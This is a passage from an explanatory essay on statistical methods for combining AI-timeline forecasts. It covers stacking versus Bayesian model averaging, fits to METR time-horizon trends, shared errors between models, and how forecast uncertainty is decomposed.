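The results were more surprising when the set included the true model. The candidates used the first variable, the first two, and so on up to all 15. With large samples, almost every method correctly put all its weight on the full model. Bayesian model averaging didn't, even though it was designed for this case. Yao and colleagues attribute this to the parameter priors. The method is optimal on average over problems drawn from those priors, but not necessarily for any particular problem.

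Stacking's weights were unstable when samples were very small. Yao and colleagues found that leave-one-out scores became poor estimates when there were fewer than about five observations per parameter.

Their examples with real data are less conclusive because nobody knows the right answer. One used 94 observations from US Senate elections and two highly correlated measures of how well a candidate's positions suited the voters. They averaged 48 regressions, none of which contained both measures. One measure was how close the candidate's positions were to the voters' own. The Bayesian average put its effect at −0.22 or +0.75, depending on how researchers had measured the positions, while stacking gave 0.00 both times. Stacking was more consistent, but that doesn't show that zero is correct.

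The other example shows why a stacking weight can't be a probability. Yao and colleagues fitted eight models to data on 3,020 households in Bangladesh, to predict which would stop using a well contaminated with arsenic. Stacking gave most of the weight to a model with flexible curves and 0.09 to a plain logistic regression. These two models aren't rival hypotheses, because the flexible model contains the plain one as a special case and would be true if the plain one were. The plain model gets 0.09 because the flexible curves behave oddly for households very close to a safe well, and mixing in the plain model evens this out slightly.

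Yao and colleagues recommend stacking over the alternatives, with pseudo-BMA+ as a substitute that requires less computation. They say the ideal is to use one larger model that includes all the candidates as special cases, instead of either method.

### Models written by a language model

Domke's *Large Language Bayes* (2025) has a language model read a description of a problem and write many candidate statistical models, then combines them by Bayesian model averaging. There is no particular reason for any of these models to be true, so Bhide, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested the same change of weights in *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings*. They replaced the Bayesian weights with a version of stacking that penalizes weights far from the Bayesian ones.

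The task was to predict US counties' yearly losses from hurricanes, inland floods and wildfires. The language model wrote 250 candidate programs for each hazard. Bhide and colleagues discarded duplicates and programs that didn't run, fitted the rest to 20 counties and tested the combinations on 10 others.

| Hazard | Largest Bayesian weight | Stacking weights | Test score, Bayesian | Test score, stacking |
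|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane | 1.000 | 0.759, 0.238, 0.003 | −5.983 | −5.999 |
| Inland flood | 1.000 | 0.588, 0.412 | −370.340 | −370.340 |
| Wildfire | 0.998 | 0.666, 0.334 | −177.922 | −177.897 |

Stacking spread the weight more widely than Bayesian model averaging, but these log scores show no improvement in its predictions. The hurricane result is the oddest, because the model with all the Bayesian weight is not among the three that stacking selected, despite the penalty, yet the two methods' scores are almost the same. With ten test counties per hazard, a modest advantage for either method would be hard to detect.

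Bhide and colleagues argue that the wider spread represents uncertainty about the models more faithfully. But they concede that their experiments don't show this, and that the result depends on how varied and how good the language model's candidates are. We can conclude only that a model can get a Bayesian weight of 1.000 even when a completely different combination predicts about as well.

### Weights for an event that hasn't happened

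Both methods need observed outcomes to set the weights, and nobody has yet observed the arrival date of an automated coder or AGI. The only direct evidence is that the event hasn't happened so far, which is weak evidence for choosing between models. If one model gave a 20% chance of arrival by today and another gave almost none, the likelihood ratio is 1 to 0.8 in favour of the second, and equal prior weights become 0.44 and 0.56. To separate the models further, a forecaster has to score them on a proxy that has data, such as a benchmark trend, or choose the weights by judgment.

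Proxy data can reveal bad weights. METR measured new AI systems regularly for over a year, and each measurement could be used to score the competing trends. Proxy data can also settle some questions. Nguyen and Fithian suspected that a task's difficulty for AI doesn't rise steadily with the time it takes a person. They tested this by fitting curves to some task families and predicting the results for others, and their curves scored better than the standard straight line on all 12 measures they used. They found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI, so progress from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is a much smaller achievement than progress from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks.

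That test concerns how to measure AI systems, though, and their model doesn't use release dates at all. For a timeline we need to know which growth curve to extend, and here the data have much less to offer. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis posted on an online forum, fits four shapes to METR's data and finds that they fit about equally well. These are the average dates at which each shape reaches a time horizon of one month and one of 125 years, the latter being the figure that the author links to the AI Futures Project's automated coder:

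| Shape of growth | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Quadratic (faster than exponential) | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Power law (can be faster or slower) | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| S-curve with a ceiling | almost never | almost never |

The leave-one-out scores of the four shapes differ by at most about 6 points, which the author treats as negligible, but plain pseudo-BMA turns a gap of 6 into odds of about 400 to 1. When the author added data on older AI systems, the largest gap shrank to about 3 points, or odds of 20 to 1. Weights that can change by a factor of 20 when someone adds a few old systems are not a sound basis for choosing between 2029, 2032 and never. Stacking weights are more stable but rest on no more information. In a comment on the same post, the undergraduate Korenblit reports that stacking gave 64% to a trend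 that bends upwards in early 2024 and the rest to a straight exponential, and calls this "a lean, not a clear win".

The choice of error measure can change how the models rank. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve to the time horizons of 15 frontier systems and found a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. But they had chosen their curve to minimise that error, while METR had minimised the error in the logarithm of the horizon. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair and that data alone can't rule out either curve.

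Later data count against Ge and colleagues' simple S-curve, in which growth is steepest in June 2025. The measurements Nguyen and Fithian analysed run to Claude Mythos in May 2026 and still show an exponential rise. But Ge and colleagues also proposed a more elaborate curve, with separate S-curves for AI systems' basic abilities and their reasoning. It gives nearly the same projections as METR's exponential until July 2026 and then levels off, so data up to May can barely distinguish the two. It also has six parameters for growth over time, so at five observations per parameter it would need 30 AI systems, twice as many as they had.

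More data of the same kind would help only gradually. Leave-one-out scoring mostly tests whether a curve can predict a missing point from its neighbours, which is much easier than predicting years beyond the last point. Some curves are also unstable when extended. *Think Fast* (2026) fits trends to the time horizons of AI systems that answer without writing out their reasoning. An exponential fits slightly better (R² of 0.87) than a hyperbolic curve (0.82), which reaches infinity on a particular date. Resampling the data changed that date a great deal.

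The proxy may also measure the wrong thing. *How to game the METR plot* argues that METR's method of estimating horizons almost guarantees that a new system which solves one more task will continue the exponential trend. If this is right, exponential models get credit for a pattern that the measurement helped to create. The argument probably goes too far, since Nguyen and Fithian drop METR's assumption of a steady link between time and difficulty and still describe the growth as an empirical finding. They raise a different concern that matters more for long-range forecasts. Current tasks take people up to about 30 hours, and there's no particular reason to expect difficulty to keep rising with time at the same rate for tasks that take months.

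Finally, some models make no prediction about the proxy. An expert survey or a base rate of success in ambitious research implies nothing about METR's time horizon, so we can't calculate a likelihood or a leave-one-out score for either. Benchmark data can determine the relative weights of the benchmark models, but someone has to decide how much weight those models should get as a group compared with everything else.

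The main argument for judgment is that it can cover every model and take in evidence that no benchmark contains. Ge and colleagues think continued exponential growth depends on whether researchers make another breakthrough as important as reasoning, and say only knowledge of the field can answer this. An expert who knows which research directions are promising has relevant knowledge that isn't in a table of past scores.

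The case against judgment is that no outcome corrects it for years, and people differ enormously in the meantime, as Epoch AI's staff did. Small choices can also change the forecast a lot. In a hypothetical example from the forum post, someone who believes in faster-than-exponential growth splits the weight 50–50 between the quadratic and the power law. Applied to the dates above, that gives an average of March 2030 for the 125-year horizon. Adding the exponential with an equal share moves the average to about December 2030. Giving the S-curve a weight of 0.25 leaves roughly a 25% chance that the horizon never reaches 125 years, and a weight of 0.05 leaves roughly 5%. The S-curve fits METR's data about as well as the other curves do, so the forecaster has to choose between those two weights on other grounds.

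## What does a shared assumption do to the weights and to the error?

All the component models may rest on the same assumption, whether a formula or a person sets the weights. If they depend on it equally, an error in the assumption makes the combined forecast less accurate but doesn't change which weights are best. A forecaster who finds the best weights therefore can't tell from them whether the assumption is true.

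### Splitting the error in two

Treat each model's forecast as a single date, such as its median. Its error is the forecast date minus the true date, which we can split into two parts:

error of model i = c + eᵢ

Here c is the shared error, the same for every model, and eᵢ is model i's own error. Suppose every model overestimates how fast spending on AI chips will grow, which makes each forecast four years too early. Then c is −4, and each model's own error is added to it. Nobody knows c in advance, so we describe it by a standard deviation. We also assume that the errors average zero and that the models' own errors are independent of c and of one another.

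In the simplest case, which *Combining Combined Forecasts* (2024) uses as its benchmark, all n models have the same error variance σ² and every pair of errors has the same correlation r. With our split, r is the fraction of each model's error variance that comes from c. A plain average of the models contains c in full, while the own errors partly cancel:

variance of the average = rσ² + (1 − r)σ²/n

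Adding models shrinks only the second term. The average of m independent models would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for m gives the effective number of models, which is how many independent models would be equally precise:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If five models each have a standard deviation of 5 years and r is 0.6, the shared error has a standard deviation of 3.9 years and each model's own error has one of 3.2 years. The average of the five has a standard deviation of 4.1 years, compared with 2.2 if the models were independent. The effective number of independent models is 5/3.4, or about 1.5. As n grows, this number approaches 1/r, so adding more such models can never raise it above 1.67.

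| Correlation r | 2 models | 5 models | 10 models | 100 models | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.2 | 1.67 | 2.78 | 3.57 | 4.81 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 1.25 | 1.47 | 1.56 | 1.66 | 1.67 |
| 0.9 | 1.05 | 1.09 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 |

The formula comes from Clemen and Winkler's *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (1985), which describes the upper limits as "remarkably low".

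Averaging the first few models gives most of the reduction in variance that averaging can provide. The variance is σ² with one model and can't fall below rσ², however many are added. Two models give half of the possible reduction and three give two thirds, whatever the value of r. *Combining forecasts* (Clemen, 1989) reports a similar result from an experiment by Libby and Blashfield, in which most of the gain in accuracy came from the first two or three forecasts.

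The width of the combined forecast depends heavily on r. Winkler (1981), in *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources*, treated forecasts as measurements with correlated errors and worked out what someone should believe after seeing them all. If our five models all give the same date, this method gives an 80% interval of 5.7 years when r is 0, 10.6 years when r is 0.6 and 12.3 years when r is 0.9. A linear pool leaves identical forecasts unchanged, so its interval would be 12.8 years whatever r is, which is the right width only if the models share all of their error.

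### Where the correlation comes from

Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, model each expert's opinion as a weighted average of some pieces of evidence plus random noise. In this model, two experts can look at entirely different evidence and still have highly correlated opinions. If each relies on a different piece of evidence, and the two pieces have a correlation of 0.8, then their opinions also have a correlation of 0.8, before any noise. The opinions of someone who studies METR's time horizons and someone who studies AI companies' revenue could be correlated in this way, since better AI systems raise both.

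Any value of r for the arrival of AGI is a judgment, because there are no past errors to correlate. Published correlations between people's estimates can't supply r, because r is the correlation between their errors. Broomell and Budescu describe a study in which 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine estimated how many pages it had sold in each year from 1965 to 1978, and the average correlation between two people's estimates was 0.60. They also list correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling. If all 13 people at *Time* had been exactly right every year, their estimates would have correlated perfectly without any error.

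If two forecasters each average 10 equally informative observations, and 6 of the 10 are the same, the correlation r between their errors is 0.6, the fraction of each forecaster's data that is shared. Together they hold 14 different observations, but the average of their forecasts is only as precise as an average of 12.5 independent observations, because it counts the 6 shared ones twice.

Adding more forecasters of this kind never makes the average more accurate than an estimate from about 17 observations, however many private observations they bring. Someone who could see all the underlying data would have no such limit. So when forecasters share data, part of the problem is that we combine their conclusions instead of their evidence. But exchanging evidence may not help if they share a false assumption.

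### Why the shared error drops out of the weights

So far every model has had the same weight. The usual method for choosing better weights goes back to *The Combination of Forecasts* (Bates and Granger, 1969). Bates and Granger combined two sets of airline passenger forecasts, using weights based on each set's past errors, and found that the combination could have a lower mean squared error than either set. By their criterion, the best weights minimize the variance of the combined error. Newbold and Granger later extended the method to any number of forecasts, according to *Forecast combinations*.

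We can apply that criterion to models with a shared error. The error of the combined forecast is

w₁(c + e₁) + … + wₙ(c + eₙ) = c + w₁e₁ + … + wₙeₙ

because the weights sum to one. If σᵢ is now the standard deviation of model i's own error, the variance is

variance of c + w₁²σ₁² + … + wₙ²σₙ²

No choice of weights changes the first term, so the best weights minimise the rest. They are proportional to 1/σᵢ² and do not depend on the shared error.

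For example, if three models' own errors have standard deviations of 2, 3 and 6 years, the models' weights are proportional to 1/4, 1/9 and 1/36, or 9:4:1.

| Standard deviation of shared error | Best weights | Combined error, best weights | Combined error, equal weights | Error of the best model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 0.64, 0.29, 0.07 | 1.6 years | 2.3 years | 2.0 years |
| 4 years | 0.64, 0.29, 0.07 | 4.3 years | 4.6 years | 4.5 years |
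| 8 years | 0.64, 0.29, 0.07 | 8.2 years | 8.3 years | 8.2 years |

The last three columns are also standard deviations. The shared error doesn't affect the weights, but it reduces the benefit of getting them right. Going from equal to best weights cuts the combined error by about a third when there is no shared error, but by only 2% when the shared error is 8 years. At that point, whether a model gets a weight of 0.3 or 0.6 affects only a small part of the combined error.

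The shared error also cancels from every comparison between models. The difference between two forecasts is

(c + eᵢ) − (c + eⱼ) = eᵢ − eⱼ

If the three models' forecasts are 2030, 2033 and 2036, the combined date is early 2031. If their shared assumption had moved every forecast four years later, the forecasts would be 2034, 2037 and 2040, with the same gaps between them. We can use the gaps to estimate how large the models' own errors are, but the gaps contain no information about the shared error c.

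Someone who judges uncertainty by how much the models disagree will therefore be overconfident. In the earlier example of five models with r = 0.6, the forecasts typically have a standard deviation of about 3.2 years around their average. Dividing by √5, as if the forecasts were independent, gives an error of 1.4 years for the average, but the true figure is 4.1. If r is 0.9 and each model's total error is unchanged, the models agree more closely, so the same calculation gives 0.7 years, while the true figure rises to 4.8.

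The weights don't depend on the shared error c only if the analyst separates it from each model's own error, because a model's past errors include both. When c is 4 years, an analyst who weights the three models by their total squared error and ignores the correlations gives the best model a weight of 0.46 instead of 0.64. This does little harm, since the combined error rises only from 4.3 to 4.4 years, but the weights no longer reflect the models' own errors alone.

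Weights chosen for a purpose other than minimising the combined error can also stop reflecting the models' own errors. Clemen's review describes a proposal by Bunn to weight each forecast by its probability of outperforming the others. The two better models in the example have own errors of 2 and 3 years. If all the errors are normally distributed, the first model is closer to the truth 63% of the time without a shared error and 55% of the time with a shared error of 4 years. This probability approaches 50% as the shared error grows, because the closer model is then whichever one's own error lies further in the direction opposite to the shared error. The weights that minimise the combined error stay at 0.69 and 0.31 whatever the size of the shared error.

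### Bayesian weights are conditional on the assumption

The shared error drops out of Bayesian weights for a similar reason. Let A be an assumption that every model in the set makes. Since Bayesian model averaging presupposes that one model in the set is true, it also takes A for granted. The weight of model k is then

wₖ = P(Mₖ | data, one model in the set is true)

Model k's weight is its probability given that the set contains the true model. To get its probability without that condition, we multiply the weight by the probability that the set contains the true model, which can't be higher than the probability of the shared assumption A.

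Suppose the three models have weights of 0.64, 0.29 and 0.07, and there is a 70% chance that one of them is the true model. Their actual probabilities are then 0.45, 0.20 and 0.05. Like Epoch AI's rescaled weights, these weights would be the same if that chance were only 7%.

More data doesn't necessarily help. With equal priors, marginal likelihoods of 0.009, 0.004 and 0.001 give these weights. If A fits the data so badly that each one is a thousand times smaller, the weights stay the same, because the factor of a thousand appears in the numerator and denominator of every weight and cancels. It also cancels in stacking, where it subtracts the same amount from the score of every combination. The evidence against A is in the absolute size of the marginal likelihoods, but the weights depend only on their ratios.

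Testing A requires a model that rejects it. Suppose such a rival has a marginal likelihood of 0.02. The average for the three original models is 0.0047, so the data favour the rival by a factor of about 4.3. If the original models had a combined prior probability of 70%, their combined posterior probability is 35%. Their weights relative to one another are still 9 : 4 : 1.

For example, the reanalysis that fitted four growth curves to METR's data converts each curve into a date for the automated coder by assuming that the coder needs a time horizon of 125 years. Even if more data clearly distinguish an exponential from a faster curve, the resulting weights can't show whether 125 years is the right requirement, because all four dates assume it.

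### Copies and near-copies

A shared assumption that affects every model equally doesn't change the weights, but duplicating only some of the models does. The same three models have marginal likelihoods in the ratio 9 : 4 : 1. If an exact copy of the second is added and all four have equal priors, the ratio becomes 9 : 4 : 4 : 1. The second model and its copy together have a weight of 0.44, up from 0.29 for the model alone, and their combined odds against either of the other models are double what the second model's were. Copies distorted the weights in the same way in Yao and colleagues' simulations.

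Exact copies are easy to spot, but forecasters more often deal with models that share most of their structure and differ in some details. Suppose models 1 and 2 are near-copies whose own errors have a correlation of 0.9, model 3 is independent of both, and each model's own error is 3 years.

| Models and weights | Weight on the similar pair | Combined own error |
|---|---|---|
| Models 1 and 3 only, equal weights | (no pair) | 2.12 years |
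| All three, equal weights | 0.67 | 2.19 years |
| All three, best weights | 0.51 | 2.09 years |

Adding the near-copy with an equal weight makes the forecast slightly worse than leaving it out. With the best weights, the near-copy and the model it resembles share about half of the total weight, almost as if they were a single model.

The analyst can get close to this by giving each family of models an equal prior and then dividing the family's share among its members. To do so, the analyst has to decide what counts as a family. For example, averaging Epoch AI's model-based and judgment-based forecasts partly double-counts Cotra's reasoning, because both sets draw on her biological anchors model.

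Some methods adjust for similarity automatically, including a formula that climate scientists use to give less weight to models that resemble one another. Luo, Kang and Luo (2025) give more weight to models whose predictions differ from the rest in *Bayesian Forecast Combination with Predictive Priors via Particle Filtering*. They report that their method forecast oil prices and US inflation and growth more accurately than Bayesian model averaging did. Such a method can correct for duplication, but it can't detect an error that every model makes, because it measures similarity by subtracting one prediction from another, which cancels the shared error.

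### Models that depend on the assumption unequally

The cancellation occurs only if every model has the full shared error. More generally, the error of model i is bᵢc + eᵢ, where bᵢ is how strongly the model depends on the assumption. The shared part of the combined error is then c times the weighted average of the bᵢ, so changing the weights can make it larger or smaller.

Let model 1 have an own error of 2 years, model 2 one of 3 years, and c a standard deviation of 4 years:

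| Dependence of model 1 | Dependence of model 2 | Best weight on model 1 | Best weight on model 2 | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 4.3 years |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 3.4 years |
| 1 | 0 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 2.5 years |
| 2 | 1 | −0.24 | 1.24 | 4.8 years |

In the second and third rows, the noisier model gets most of the weight because it depends less on the assumption. This is a reason to keep something like a base-rate model alongside several trend extrapolations. The base-rate model's own error is probably large, but a change in the benchmark trend wouldn't affect it.

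The negative weight in the last row makes sense because, when the models depend on the assumption unequally, c no longer cancels from the difference between their forecasts, and their disagreement becomes evidence about c. Suppose model 1 gives 2030 and model 2 gives 2036. Model 1 depends on the assumption twice as strongly, so its earlier date suggests that the assumption is making both forecasts too early. The best combined date is around the middle of 2037, later than either forecast.

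A negative weight is harder to use with whole distributions, because it can produce negative probabilities in a linear pool and stacking doesn't allow it. It is also hard to estimate, because it is sensitive to the correlation between the models' errors. If two models have total errors of 5 and 6 years, the best weight on the worse model is 0.21 when the correlation is 0.7, 0.08 when it is 0.8 and −0.29 when it is 0.9. Clemen and Winkler (1986), writing about economic forecasts, warn that estimates of how errors vary together can be quite unstable without large datasets, especially when the correlations are high. AI forecasters have far less data than economists, so a negative weight would have to come from an argument about how each model works, and even then a weight of zero might be wiser.

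### What resolved forecasts can reveal

Once the outcome of a forecast is known, we can estimate c. If five models' errors were −5, −4, −4, −4 and −3 years, c was probably about −4, because the errors average −4 and barely differ. But this is only one observation of c, however many models took part.

How a forecaster should handle a shared error depends on whether it persists across questions. If the models are repeatedly four years too early, the forecaster can move the next forecast later. If the average errors on three separate questions are −4, +3 and −2 years, there is no consistent direction to correct for. But forecasts like these seem to miss by about three years, so the next forecast's range should be wide enough to allow for an error of that size.

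Setting weights automatically from resolved forecasts can also give misleading results. Suppose the three models from the main example all predicted the same date and stated their own errors, 2, 3 and 6 years, as their uncertainty. If the event happens on that date, their likelihoods give Bayesian weights of 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17, starting from equal priors. If it happens eight years later, the weights are less than 0.01, 0.12 and 0.88. The model with the largest own error gets most of the weight because its wider distribution gave more probability to a miss that large. That is a good reason to trust its stated uncertainty more than the others', but the first model may still contain the best information about everything except the assumption that failed.

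For AI timelines, the only resolved forecasts that can help are of benchmark scores and intermediate steps, such as the speed-up in AI progress by November that was very unlikely under the AI Futures Project's models. These forecasts can test assumptions that also affect the later date, such as how quickly AI speeds up research. They reveal much less about assumptions that only matter later, such as how long a task an automated coder must be able to handle.

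### What the weights can still be used for

When all the models depend equally on an assumption, the weights remain meaningful for questions that take the assumption as given. Suppose an official wants to know how soon an automated coder could arrive if nobody slows development down. The August forecasts all assume no slowdown, so the official can use a weighted combination of them without estimating how likely a slowdown is. To forecast the actual date, the official would also need a probability for a slowdown and a forecast for the case where one occurs.

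The weights also remain useful for comparing models. A model with a weight of 0.64 has a much smaller own error than one with a weight of 0.07, and knowing this might help a research group decide which model to develop further.

Comparisons between scenarios can be more reliable than the dates. Suppose someone runs the same three models twice, once with the expected supply of chips and once with half that supply, and the combined date moves from 2031 to 2034. If a mistaken assumption about what an automated coder needs makes both dates four years too early, the estimated delay of three years is still correct. If the mistaken assumption is about how much progress depends on chips, it affects the two runs differently, so the estimated delay will be wrong too.

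## How is forecast uncertainty divided, and which part do the models leave out?

The width of a linear pool comes from the spread within each model's forecast and the distance between the forecasts. An error common to all the models doesn't change the distance between their forecasts, so the pool's width accounts for it only if the modellers widened their own forecasts to allow for it.

### Kinds of uncertainty

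Chance variation is the uncertainty that would remain even if we knew exactly how AI progress works. For example, a research team may happen on an important idea this year or in three years, and an earthquake may close a chip factory.

Parameter uncertainty is uncertainty about the numbers in a model. For example, Lifland and Kokotajlo used the same model but disagreed about how quickly AI abilities double, which moved the forecast date for the automated coder by four months. Structural uncertainty is uncertainty about the model's form, such as whether the time horizon's doubling time stays constant or keeps shrinking.

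Finally, nobody knows what people will decide about spending, regulation or pauses. Forecasters often leave these decisions out of the distribution and make the forecast conditional on an assumption about them, as the AI Futures Project did when it assumed no slowdown. Similarly, climate scientists usually handle uncertainty about human behaviour by running their models under several emissions scenarios. *Model dependence in multi-model climate ensembles* (Abramowitz, Herger and colleagues, 2019) puts this uncertainty in a separate category.

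The boundary between parameters and structure depends partly on how someone writes the model. Draper (1995), in *Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty*, describes how a modeller can replace one fixed assumption with a family of alternatives and add a new parameter that sets which one applies. The AI Futures Project's model does this for the shape of its growth curve.

Statisticians call chance variation aleatory uncertainty and ignorance epistemic uncertainty, but the boundary between them is disputed. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, suggest calling uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it with more data or better models, and aleatory otherwise. Under this rule, the label depends on who is forecasting. For example, the date of a breakthrough may be pure chance to an outsider but partly predictable to an employee who has seen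 the experiments.

Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026) add, in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, that even a description of chance relies on incomplete knowledge. Engineers treat the wind load on a building as random, but they use limited records to estimate how much it varies. Some fields still separate the two kinds of uncertainty. According to *Treatment of Uncertainty* (National Academies Press), the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee wanted earthquake analysts to treat chance (aleatory uncertainty) and ignorance (epistemic uncertainty) separately and show users the epistemic part in full.

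### Splitting the variance

We can avoid part of this dispute by dividing uncertainty according to where it appears in the models. Take a linear pool in which model k has weight wₖ, mean date μₖ and standard deviation σₖ, and let μ be the weighted average of the means. The distance of the arrival date T from the pool's mean is

T − μ = (T − μₖ) + (μₖ − μ)

Now square both sides and average over the dates that model k considers possible. Under that model T − μₖ averages zero, so the cross term disappears and leaves σₖ² + (μₖ − μ)². Averaging over the models gives

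total variance = Σ wₖσₖ² + Σ wₖ(μₖ − μ)²

The first sum is the within-model part and the second is the between-model part. Suppose two equally weighted models have means of 2029 and 2035 and standard deviations of 3 and 5 years. The pool's mean is 2032, and

- the within-model part is (9 + 25)/2 = 17
- the between-model part is (9 + 9)/2 = 9
- the total is 26, which is a standard deviation of 5.1 years.

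Disagreement between the models accounts for about a third of the total variance. Someone who used only the model with the earlier forecast would report a standard deviation of 3 years. The variance would still divide into 17 within the models and 9 between them even if a shared mistake had made both forecasts ten years too early.

The within-model part combines chance with whatever parameter uncertainty the modeller included. It may also contain structural uncertainty if the model has a parameter for it.

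### The entropy version

The variance formula fails for a forecaster who gives some probability to "never", because the arrival date then has no mean. We can instead ask a yes-or-no question, such as whether an automated coder will exist by 2030, and measure uncertainty by entropy. For an event with probability p, this is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Uncertainty is measured as entropy, in bits. A certain forecast has 0 bits and a 50% forecast has 1 bit, the maximum. Total uncertainty is the entropy of the averaged probability, which equals the average entropy of the individual forecasts plus a term for their disagreement. *Variance-Gated Ensembles* (2026) describes that term as how much the predictions would change if we knew which version of the model was correct.

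| Forecasts | Total | Average within forecasts | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% and 30% | 1.00 bit | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 70% and 70% | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0 |
| 50%, 60% and 90% | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.10 |

In the second row, the disagreement is zero whether the two forecasters worked independently or both relied on the same mistaken report. The third row contains the August forecasts for an automated coder by early 2030. Lifland and Kokotajlo were 40 percentage points apart, but disagreement makes up only about 11% of the total uncertainty. This is mostly because forecasts of 50% and 60% are close to maximum uncertainty.

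These shares also depend on the measure. For the forecasts of 70% and 30%, disagreement is 12% of the entropy but 16% of the variance. Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026) show in *Subjective Risk Decomposition* that both splits come from the same formula with different scoring rules. The log score gives the entropy version and squared error gives the variance version.

They also show that how we interpret disagreement between the models depends on how we plan to use them. If we intend to pick one model but don't know which, the disagreement is uncertainty about that choice. If we have committed to using the average forecast, the same quantity is just part of that forecast's entropy.

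### What neither part contains

The formula Alamri and colleagues derive has a third term, which measures how far the combined forecast is from the true probabilities. Suppose two forecasters say 70%, but someone who knew all the relevant facts would say 20%. The disagreement is still zero and the total is still 0.88 bits, while the missing third term is 0.84 bits. Nobody can calculate this term from the forecasts alone, because it requires the true probability.

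More data may not remove this error. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) distinguishes variation from limited data, which disappears as the dataset grows, from the bias of a wrong model, which remains even with unlimited data.

Modellers can include a shared uncertainty in their distributions or leave it out. Suppose two models give the same date, and both use the same uncertain figure for growth in computing power. Uncertainty in that figure gives both dates a shared error with a standard deviation of 4 years, and each model also has an independent error with a standard deviation of 3 years. A modeller who includes both errors reports a standard deviation of 5 years, since 4² + 3² = 5², while one who treats the growth figure as known reports 3 years.

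| | Within-model part | Between-model part | Linear pool | Combined as if independent | Actual error of the average date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both modellers include the shared uncertainty | 25 | 0 | 5.0 years | 3.5 years | 4.5 years |
| Neither includes it | 9 | 0 | 3.0 years | 2.1 years | 4.5 years |

The last three columns are standard deviations. When the modellers state the shared uncertainty, the linear pool includes it in the within-model variance. The pool is slightly too wide because it doesn't account for the independent errors partly cancelling.

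Multiplying the two densities together as if they were independent pieces of evidence shrinks the shared uncertainty along with everything else. Averaging the dates and dividing the standard deviation by √2 makes the same mistake. (The logarithmic pool avoids it because its weights sum to one.)

In the second row, neither part of the variance includes the shared uncertainty, and no pooling rule can recover it. A modeller may mention an assumption in the text and still leave it out of the distribution. For example, the widths of the August forecasts don't account for a slowdown, and the spread between the four growth curves' dates doesn't account for an error in the 125-year requirement.

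Economists often use disagreement between forecasters as a measure of uncertainty. Lahiri and Sheng (2010), in *Measuring forecast uncertainty by disagreement*, split forecast errors into individual errors and shocks that affect everyone. They show that total uncertainty equals disagreement plus how variable forecasters expect the common shocks to be. How closely disagreement approximates the total therefore depends on how stable conditions are and how far ahead people are forecasting. AI timelines are forecasts made years ahead in a fast-changing field, so disagreement alone is probably a poor guide to their uncertainty. Even the full formula covers only the shocks that forecasters think might happen.

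The total uncertainty sometimes includes an error that the models share, but misclassifies it as noise in the data. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, generated artificial data from a known curve that was hard to learn on one side, where there was almost no noise. They trained ten neural networks on the same data from different random starting points. On the hard side, the networks' predictions were systematically wrong but differed little from one another. Their noise estimates there were much too high, because training treated the prediction errors as random variation in the data.

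The researchers also trained networks on 20 new datasets drawn from the same source. Their predictions varied more than those of the original ten networks, which had all learned from one dataset and so didn't reflect the variation due to the choice of dataset. Jiménez and colleagues recommend treating estimates of epistemic uncertainty as lower bounds. For AI timelines, a poor fit to past benchmark scores might similarly be mistaken for noise and widen the forecast.

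### Climate projections by source and lead time

Hawkins and Sutton (2009), in *The Potential to Narrow Uncertainty in Regional Climate Predictions*, carried out a three-way split with 15 climate models, each run under the same three emissions scenarios. They fitted a smooth curve to each of the 45 temperature projections and measured

- internal variability, the climate's natural fluctuations, by the scatter around the curves
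- model uncertainty by the variance between the models' curves within a scenario, averaged over the scenarios
- scenario uncertainty by the variance between the three scenarios' average curves.

They added the three parts of the uncertainty together, assuming the parts don't interact. They gave more weight to models that had reproduced recent warming well, though this hardly affected the results.

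| Forecast for | Main sources of uncertainty in regional temperature |
|---|---|
| The next decade | Internal variability, 40–60% of the total in most regions |
| The fourth decade ahead | Model uncertainty almost everywhere, more than 70% at high latitudes |
| The ninth decade ahead | Scenario uncertainty in much of the world, model uncertainty at high latitudes |

This showed funders what research could achieve. Better models could reduce uncertainty at every lead time, while better measurements of the current climate would mainly improve forecasts for the next decade or so. AI forecasters could make a similar table by running several models under the same assumptions about spending and regulation, but the lead times would probably be different. Emissions scenarios hardly affect temperatures for the first few decades because the climate responds slowly, whereas a ban on large training runs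 could delay AI progress much sooner.

Hawkins and Sutton warn that their estimates are probably lower limits, because the models didn't cover the full range of behaviour consistent with past observations and the analysis neglected carbon-cycle feedbacks. They add that learning more about such feedbacks may widen the measured uncertainty. That would be an improvement, because the forecast would include something modellers used to leave out. The shares can also change with the choice of simulations, as Abramowitz and colleagues point out, so they partly reflect which models and scenarios were available.

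### Draper's case for wider intervals

Analysts commonly search the data for the best model and then calculate their uncertainty as if they had known that model was correct. Draper argues that this usually makes intervals too narrow, because it sets the uncertainty between models to zero. He cites simulations by Adams, who tried 114 ways of building a regression on data in which the explanatory variables had no relation to the outcome. A valid significance test should have given an average p-value of 0.5, but every method that used a standard procedure to select variables gave an average below 0.01, which would normally count as strong evidence of a relation.

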